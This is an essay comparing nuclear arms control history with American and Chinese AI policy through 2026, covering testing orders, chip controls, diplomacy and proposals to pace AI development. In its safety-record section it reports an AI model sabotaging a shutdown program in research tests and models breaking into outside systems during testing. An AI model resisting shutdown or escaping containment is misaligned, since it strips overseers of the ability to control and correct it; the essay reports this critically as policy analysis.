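The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, signed in July 1991, was the first treaty to cut long-range forces instead of capping them. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Negotiators assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile to avoid arguments over individual missiles, so every missile of the largest Soviet type counted as ten. Inspectors could check that a missile carried no more than its assigned number. The two sides also exchanged the radio data from their missile tests, which had been a source of dispute under SALT II.

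START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. New START replaced the original START in 2011, allowing each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use, and 1,550 deployed warheads. This time, inspectors counted the warheads actually on a missile. A team arriving at a base received a list of the warheads on every missile there, then chose one missile to inspect. The hosts removed the nose cone and covered the warheads so the visitors could count them without seeing their design. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests why hiding the design was as important as counting the warheads.

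A few such visits can discourage large-scale cheating. If a country put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and inspectors checked ten missiles at random each year, the chance of finding at least one violation in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Over two years it would rise to 88%. The treaty allowed up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, though some would be to bomber bases. The two countries carried out 328 inspections in all and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about movements and other changes.

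New START still left many weapons uncounted. It counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, although some could carry up to 20. It did not cover warheads in storage or short-range weapons, where Russia had the advantage. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defense research institute CSBA, some experts had wanted a shorter extension in 2021, conditional on talks about Russia's short-range and new kinds of weapons. President Biden instead extended the treaty for the full five years without conditions.

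### How much credit the treaties deserve

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has a little over 12,000 today. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, attribute the cuts in American and Russian stockpiles since the Cold War to a series of agreements between the two countries. But no treaty required either government to dismantle any warheads. The treaties restricted missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them, and each country could store the warheads it removed.

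In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 20,800 long-range warheads under START's counting rules. New START allowed the United States and Russia a combined 3,100. That drop of 17,700 is about 30% of the worldwide fall of some 58,000 since 1986. The INF Treaty accounts for a few thousand more. Most of the rest were warheads in reserve or short-range weapons, including those covered by the 1991 announcements. No treaty limited either kind. The American stockpile had also shrunk by about a quarter between 1967 and 1986, before any agreement required cuts, as the armed services retired old weapons.

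The end of the Cold War was probably the largest cause of the cuts. It removed the reason for most of the weapons, and Russia could not afford to maintain all of the Soviet ones. The treaties also helped. They set an order for the cuts and let each side confirm that the other was making them, and a government that can count its rival's deployed weapons has less need for a large reserve. New START also kept both sides' long-range forces within its limits after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, when friendly relations could no longer explain the restraint.

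### Violations

Critics of arms control can point to real violations. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a large radar deep inside the country could also help direct interceptors. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 750 kilometers from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration declared it a violation in 1985. The Soviet government denied this until 1989, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down. Dodge argues that the admission came from political change in Moscow and had little to do with American pressure. The radar never went into operation, but the dispute took six years to settle even though the evidence was visible from space.

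Russia's violation of the INF Treaty did more damage. The treaty allowed Russia to test a missile over long distances from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for use at sea. American intelligence concluded that Russia had tested a new cruise missile in this way, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American inspectors had no right to look at the missile. The State Department announced the violation in 2014, but the United States didn't call a meeting of the treaty's dispute commission until 2016. Russia denied the violation and deployed about 100 of the missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

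New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the numerical limits. The State Department could no longer certify that Russia was complying. *The Aftermath*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that a later official assessment found Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024.

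Dodge sees a pattern in these cases. Before a treaty is approved, its supporters promise that the United States will punish cheating. Afterward, officials who have staked their reputations on the treaty are slow to admit that the other side is violating it. She quotes Fred Iklé, later a senior official under Reagan, who argued that detecting a violation achieves little unless the violator expects serious consequences. Germany's rearmament between the wars supports her argument. Allied inspectors at first had almost unlimited access to the country, but their governments still did not enforce the arms limits.

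This is a strong argument against relying on a treaty without being ready to respond when someone breaks it, but a weaker one for having no treaty. The INF Treaty eliminated 1,846 Soviet missiles, and it was about a quarter of a century before the United States accused Russia of replacing them with similar ones. Without the treaty, Russia could have openly built as many as it liked. Dodge also argues that American restraint does not affect what rivals build, and notes that the United States and Russia agreed to cut their long-range warheads in 2002, the year the United States left the ABM Treaty. But Russia abandoned START II the day after that withdrawal, freeing itself to keep MIRVs on its land-based missiles, and Vladimir Putin later cited American missile defenses as the reason for several new weapons.

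### Whether arms control fails where it is needed

The strategist Colin Gray argued more broadly in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that states want arms control most when they are hostile to each other, but hostile states will not give up weapons they may need. Agreements therefore come only after the hostility has faded, when they are largely unnecessary. Keith Payne quotes Gray's joke, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?", in a foreword to Dodge's paper.

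The deepest cuts fit Gray's argument, since they came between 1987 and the late 1990s. SALT fits it less well, because Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbor, where Soviet ships were in port, less than three weeks before he signed the agreements in Moscow. An analysis in War on the Rocks that looks beyond the American and Russian cases also finds that rivals can reach agreements when relations are tense. Gray could fairly reply that SALT left out MIRVs, the weapon that mattered most at the time. But even that limited agreement stopped the growth in launchers and protected the satellites that both sides relied on.

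Coe and Vaynman's theory explains this mixed record better than hostility alone does. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals in both 1964 and 1972, but by 1972 each could count the other's silos from space. If the theory is right, a government that wants limits on a hostile rival should work on better ways to verify compliance without giving away secrets, instead of waiting for relations to improve.

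### After New START

In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me." But the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response to the offer (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). That day Trump wrote that nuclear experts should instead work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026).

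The next day Thomas DiNanno of the State Department told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate, RFE/RL reported. The administration also wants to limit China, which has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2019 to more than 600 warheads. China has long said that the United States and Russia, which each have several times as many warheads, should cut their arsenals first. This disagreement makes a new treaty harder to negotiate than the one that expired.

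Dodge considers Russia's offer a trap in which the United States would have kept to the limits while Russia ignored them. Like the test pauses, the offer relied on each side to match the other's restraint, but a nuclear test is much easier to detect than an extra warhead inside a missile. The United States could still have accepted, watched the launchers by satellite and ended the arrangement if Russia added more. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

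The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that the United States and Russia agreed to keep talking, but says both seem poised to deploy more weapons. Neither would have to build new missiles first. The United States could reopen 56 launch tubes that it disabled on its submarines to meet New START's limits, and add warheads to some of its 400 Minuteman missiles, which now carry one each. Trump is also pursuing Golden Dome, a missile defense for the whole country. If Russia and China expect it to work, they will have the same reason to add warheads that the United States had in the 1960s.

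In May 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. Countries without nuclear weapons could now point out that the nuclear powers had promised to negotiate on disarmament, yet no limits on the two largest arsenals remained in force.

The United States can still count Russian silos and submarines by satellite, but its inspectors no longer count the warheads on the missiles. ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* (2026) quotes a warning that the United States will have "a less and less precise picture" of Russian forces. The United States never had inspectors in China. In 2021, private researchers using commercial satellite pictures found about 300 new missile silos under construction in Chinese deserts. The pictures could not show how many silos would hold missiles, or how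 many warheads each missile would carry.

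## The American approach to AI in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, American AI policy has followed the national strategy more closely than American nuclear policy ever did. The United States spent decades negotiating limits on nuclear weapons before the last of them lapsed, but it began by refusing to negotiate over AI. Private companies own the technology and pay for it, and federal testing of new models is voluntary. Officials promote American products abroad while trying to keep the best chips from China. President Trump has repeatedly rejected international control of AI, although his administration has reached a few small agreements about it with Beijing.

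On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," as Dodge and Hochberg recall. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden-era rule on exports of advanced chips, two days before it was due to take effect, because it "would have stifled American innovation." The administration did not take up safety testing in earnest until 2026, after AI models had become much better at breaking into computers.

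### Private money and the stock market

In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX to put $500 billion into AI infrastructure. No legislature had to approve the money, which supporters call the main advantage of private funding, but nobody could force the investors to spend it. By July 2026, spending was well behind the announced plan, according to Dodge and Hochberg.

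Six days after Trump's announcement, the chip designer Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Investors were reacting to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained for less than $6 million. DeepSeek had also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download and run it. Dodge and Hochberg believe that DeepSeek almost certainly used the output of Western models to train R1, and that China releases free models in a way that damages the leading American companies' business. Whether or not that was the motive, DeepSeek wiped out a great deal of American wealth by giving away a good model. Taxpayers funded the Manhattan Project, so the Soviet Union had no comparable way to hurt it.

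AI shares fell sharply again in the autumn of 2026. Shareholders bore the losses both times, as the strategy intends. But a government that relies on private money can't control how much is available. If capital becomes scarce, companies may build fewer data centers, which would slow AI development. They may also release models sooner to earn money, or cut safety work that brings in no revenue. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

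### Voluntary testing

By May 2026, five developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had given NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not provide for publishing the results and left out some leading developers.

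The administration went further after AI models suddenly became better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old. Anthropic at first shared the model only with selected organizations that could use it for defense. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026), Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted a new executive order from an administration that had resisted most proposals to regulate AI.

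Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, decides based on classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, which get time to repair their systems before attackers can use the model.

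The government cannot use the 30 days to block a release, because the order rules out any compulsory license or approval for new models. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The Congressional Research Service warns that dangerous models could escape this review if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. The threshold also covers only hacking. A model could fall below it and still help someone make a biological weapon, or ignore its operators' instructions.

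Another problem is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. However, adding this step would make the process take longer.

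The government is also a customer for the models it reviews. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model for hacking may not be the best judge of whether that model is too dangerous to release. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both produced nuclear material and decided whether production was safe.

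### Secret rules and informal pressure

The administration finalized its testing framework by the beginning of August 2026 but kept it confidential. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had not published the framework or indicated when it might. In October the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Developers do not have to release the results of a review or disclose that they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive."

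A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers mostly have not. The review may not apply to open-source models, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which cites unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. If so, it omits models that developers cannot recall once thousands of people have downloaded them.

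There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let a developer train a model to do badly on them. But these reasons do not justify secrecy about who takes part or how a company becomes a trusted partner. By contrast, the federal quality rules for nuclear plants are open to both the operators and the people who live nearby.

The testing may be less voluntary than the order suggests because, according to Mondaq's analysis, companies that decline risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the administration also delayed the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In September Trump wrote that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.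 The government can therefore sometimes stop a release, but no published standard tells companies when it will. Developers may respond by staying on good terms with the White House, which would not necessarily make their models safer.

### The safety record in 2026

Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the United States had taken steps to keep AI advancing "safely and responsibly." But in the preceding months, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. These were basic failures of quality control, because the companies had not contained a potentially dangerous product while testing it.

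The June order would have done little to prevent them. It offers the government access shortly before a developer shares a finished model with partners, but these failures happened while companies were still testing. The order also does not require developers to report such incidents. The companies did disclose them, which was a better response than the Soviet government's after Chernobyl. But outsiders learn only about the failures that a company has noticed and chosen to report.

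In May 2025, the research group Palisade tested models for another kind of fault, resisting shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100. The setting was artificial, and newer models have replaced o3. Still, a reactor whose shutdown button failed 7% of the time would not get a license, and the NSA's hacking threshold is not designed to detect this kind of fault.

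Companies that monitor their AI models have caught some serious misuse, but they have not prevented all of the harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out 80% to 90% of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. About four of the intrusions succeeded. In September 2026 the company said it had stopped several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

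According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they should be held accountable for what they create. The nuclear industry's experience supports Bessent, since its self-policing worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. As of July 2026, a general federal requirement to test AI models before release existed only in proposed legislation. The United States has had no AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, but that is weak evidence that its quality control works, because the most capable models are only months old.

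### Exporting American AI

In July 2025 Trump ordered a program to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to software. Its stated purpose is to have American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide (George Mason University, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320*, 2025). The program is a form of soft power, much like Atoms for Peace, except that American companies now own what they sell.

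The nuclear record suggests that such exports bring lasting influence only if the customer continues to need the supplier. A foreign company that rents an American model over the internet is like a utility that buys enriched fuel, because the seller can stop the supply. A company that downloads an open model is more like India with its natural-uranium reactor, because it can keep using the model without the supplier. Within weeks of R1's release, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia began offering it, so even customers of American companies could choose a Chinese model.

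Washington has also given foreign customers a reason to be cautious. In June 2026 the administration briefly suspended foreign access to some American models. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. The government may have had a sound security reason. But in the 1970s, buyers of American nuclear fuel found other suppliers when their terms suddenly changed, and buyers of AI can switch much faster than a country can build an enrichment plant.

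In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive AI technology. etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) reports that the declaration covers goods, software and knowledge that would give an adversary a substantial military or intelligence advantage. The partners plan joint working groups on supply chains, AI security and other subjects. China's foreign ministry objected to closed "small circles" in AI.

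The San Francisco declaration is an agreement among governments, and an administration that opposes global rules evidently found it useful. It resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also tried to stop buyers from getting sensitive technology from one country after another had refused them. But the Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union from the start, while the declaration leaves out China, the supplier most likely to sell to a customer that the United States has turned down.

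### Chip controls and their leaks

The strongest American measure against China is the control of advanced chips, which are used to train and run AI models. Unlike model testing, these controls are compulsory, and they are the part of the strategy most directly aimed at limiting what a rival builds. In November 2026 Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was still Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's best (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

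The controls have leaked in several ways. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services, which let customers rent computing power without importing the chips. Chinese customers also used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had nominally barred users in China. Dodge and Hochberg, who collected these cases, favor the controls but say enforcement is far too lax.

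On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access, including access through data centers in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that Beijing threatened countermeasures and that its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Chip makers and the armed forces use these minerals. China can therefore answer a control on one scarce input with a control on another, which the Soviet Union could not do when Groves was buying up the world's uranium.

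The controls have probably slowed China, though nobody can say by how much. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind." American officials made similar guesses about Soviet industry in the 1940s. Weak demand for the H200 could mean that China's own chips are improving, or that its government is willing to accept worse ones for a while to stop depending on American suppliers. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's advantage in such inputs will halve in five to ten years. A delay of that length would not stop China from eventually catching up, but it would be valuable if the United States used it to make AI safer.

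### The argument that only denial can work

The fullest case for this strategy comes from Michaela Dodge, the defense scholar who also criticized the record of nuclear arms control, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that AI is not a weapon that inspectors can count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change an inspector could see. A country's strength in AI depends on computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and they think none of these can be capped or inspected.

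They also expect China to cheat. They write that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. And because China is behind in models and chips, any agreed slowdown would help it catch up. They conclude that the United States should deny chips, cloud services, software and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, press its allies to do the same, and advance its own AI as quickly as possible.

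The concern about cheating has a strong historical basis, since the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons program after signing a ban. Supporters of denial cite leaks in the chip controls as evidence that a treaty would be impossible to enforce, but those leaks count against denial too, because it depends on stopping them. Denial also requires much more cooperation than the word "unilateral" suggests, because the machines and factories that make advanced chips are spread across several allied countries.

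Their advice to go as fast as possible is the weakest part of the argument, because they also take seriously the danger that AI models will resist human control. Denial might lower the risk from China's program by delaying it, but haste could raise the risk from the American one. In the earlier example, if denial cut the Chinese risk from 10% to 8% and haste raised the American risk from 5% to 7%, the joint risk would barely change, from 14.5% to 14.4%. These numbers are invented, but they show that denial can delay a rival and still leave both countries in about as much danger as before. Denial also doesn't help either government learn what the other has built.

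### Trump and Kratsios at the United Nations

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He also asked for AI to be renamed "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. However, he also said that "we have to be careful."

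Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance," the Turkish outlet Anews reported. He said that America's elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people. In his view, the United States was already acting responsibly, so he saw no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global institutions.

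This position is coherent for most uses of AI. A country can decide for itself how its schools and hospitals use chatbots. The position works less well for a model that can attack computers anywhere, because neither Americans nor Chinese citizens have a say in how the other country's developers test their models for safety.

The heads of the two best-known American AI developers, Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, took a different view at the same Security Council meeting. They said that no single actor should dominate AI and urged governments to cooperate on its risks. Earlier that month, Amodei had called on companies to slow development and give independent evaluators full access. Company heads have commercial reasons to want rules, which may burden smaller competitors more, but giving outsiders full access would also expose their own companies' mistakes.

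Before the General Assembly met, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for global governance of AI. Neither the United States nor China, the two leading countries in AI, supported the binding measures. Global rules would have little effect on the most advanced models unless at least one of them changed its position.

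### What China has proposed

China has been much more welcoming than the United States to international institutions for AI, though not to strict limits. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposed organization as a way for China to write the rules, obtain technology and slow down the country in the lead.

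Some Chinese experts are just as suspicious of American proposals. Experts quoted by Qi in the state-run *Global Times* described both American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so as ways of containing China. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." He wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such restrictions would be narrower than a general slowdown, but they would cover one of the dangers that most worry American researchers.

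Each country therefore tends to treat the other's proposals as attempts to gain an advantage, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan and Gromyko's reply. The suspicion may be partly justified on both sides, because sharing technology benefits the country that is behind and freezing the existing order benefits the one that is ahead. The two could still share an interest in preventing accidents.

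### The September agreement with Beijing

Xi's state visit to Washington began on 23 September, the day Kratsios spoke at the Security Council. By its end, the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed this in writing, China in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the United States in a White House fact sheet. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

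Bessent had pressed for the incident channel in talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the world's two leading AI powers needed to move from secrecy toward more transparency. The channel might matter a good deal if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake and Beijing needed to know quickly that it was not under attack. The incidents earlier in the year had made such a scenario plausible.

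However, the United States and China did not announce what counts as an incident or what each must tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to “super intelligence” dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump also set limits on openness, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He claimed a lead of at least a year.

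*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) calls these arrangements confidence-building measures, not arms control. They are voluntary, restrain neither country's AI development, and include no verification or enforcement. They are meant to reduce secrecy and help rivals avoid accidental war. Lonergan also notes that the United States and China affirmed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Trump's agreements continue work begun under Biden.

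### The November meetings

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the next round to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would be a modest way to spread quality control abroad, much as nuclear operators shared their methods after Chernobyl. But the American side would have to decide how much it could tell China about the tests that the June order classifies.

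Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. If both leaders share that understanding, it is a negotiated limit, though a very loose one. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control.

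TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained which military actions count as "major" under the understanding, how much a human must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance. A commander with thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation takes part in the decision but may not control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI in order to act faster than its opponents, so commanders are likely to face this kind of time pressure.

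A satellite also could not show whether a human approved an attack. By Schelling's standard, this is a poor subject for unwritten restraint, because neither side can see whether the other is keeping its word. The understanding still has some value because it states what both leaders consider reckless and gives officers in both countries an argument against handing such decisions to a machine.

The dialogue and the incident channel have made less visible progress. The Taiwanese outlet udn reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of talks. But on 3 December The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, described the status of the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen.

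Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, has suggested that as a next step the United States and China align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents each must report. They could do this without slowing down or opening their laboratories. The commission set up under SALT helped the United States and the Soviet Union explain suspicious silos and shelters to each other, but it worked from an agreed text, and both sides could already see the silos. Trump and Xi have another chance to take up the incident channel in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

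## Whether one country can slow AI alone, and whether an agreement could be checked

The dialogue between Washington and Beijing leaves both governments free to develop AI as fast as they can. If the United States wanted to slow down for safety, it could do so alone and hope to stay ahead, or it could ask China to slow down too. Acting alone makes sense if the American lead is long enough to allow real caution. For an agreement to make sense, each country would have to be able to detect cheating by the other in time.

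### How long the American lead is

Epoch AI, a research group, compares models on an index that combines many benchmark tests into a single score. Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the top of the index, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Trump's claim of "at least a year" is within that range but well above the average. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that Anthropic puts its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to 12 months.

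Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure a lead. American companies sometimes hold back their best models for months, so comparing released models may understate how far ahead they are. Index points are also hard to convert into months. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points should equal about seven months. But Epoch AI also found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, which corresponded to a delay of only four months.

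The Chinese company Moonshot revived the argument in July 2026 by releasing Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 of the 35 benchmark results Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 12. A developer can choose which results to publish, but an outside index also ranked K3 third, behind those two models.

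### What a lead can buy

A simple calculation shows how much caution a lead allows. Measure capability in months of progress at full speed. If the leader is L months ahead and continues at a fraction s of full speed, while its rival moves at a fraction r, the rival draws level after

L ÷ (r − s) months.

Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead over China and halves its speed while China continues at full speed. China then catches up in 14 months (7 ÷ (1 − 0.5)). If China depends on American releases and therefore slows to three-quarters speed, it catches up in 28 months.

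| American lead | American speed | Chinese speed | China draws level after | Extra time the US has gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Stopped | Full | 7 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | Half | Full | 14 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | Half | Three-quarters | 28 months | 14 months |
| 7 months | Half | Half | Never | No limit |
| 4 months | Half | Full | 8 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | Half | Full | 24 months | 12 months |

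The last column shows how much longer the United States has taken than it would have needed at full speed to make the same progress. If the rival moves at full speed, this extra time always equals the original lead. A leader can decide when to use its lead, but it gets more time than that only if the rival slows down too. The case for acting alone therefore depends heavily on whether China would slow down without being asked.

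### Proposals to pace the frontier

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. About a week later, in August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposed some ways the US could start domestically.

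The same group had recently published AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The August proposals instead start with American regulation and leave an agreement for later, if possible. The group wrote them in about a week and calls them tentative.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computing power, or compute, only to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule might require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share. A company that used this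 share to improve its products would be paying for research that its competitors could copy.

Instead of dividing the compute, the government could restrict companies to using older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow how quickly each model can be used to build the next, and it would give the public access to a model before it was used to develop its successor.

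The group would prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might cap it at 1% a month. Three companies that each ran this risk would together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. The group admits that this is enormous compared with what aviation rules allow, which is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Its example assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe without any limits. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make such estimates, and a government could distort them to punish a company it disliked.

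Current practice is far from the proposed shares. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that during one week in July, Anthropic used 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work. The proposed 25% is a share of all compute, including compute used to serve customers, so the gap is more than 19 percentage points.

Anthropic has since tried a small slowdown of its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Smaller research projects continue, and the company will extend the delay if its safeguards are not ready, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead Anthropic thinks it has over Chinese developers. Its American competitors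 are often only a few months behind or ahead, so they are most likely to gain from the delay, which is why Amodei wants a federal law. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that before the delay Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Whether China would slow down too

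The AI Futures Project expects American restraint to slow China because Chinese companies would have fewer American algorithms to copy or steal and weaker American models to distill, which means training their own models on another model's output. The group puts the current American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. By the formula above, China would move at between one-third and two-thirds of full speed.

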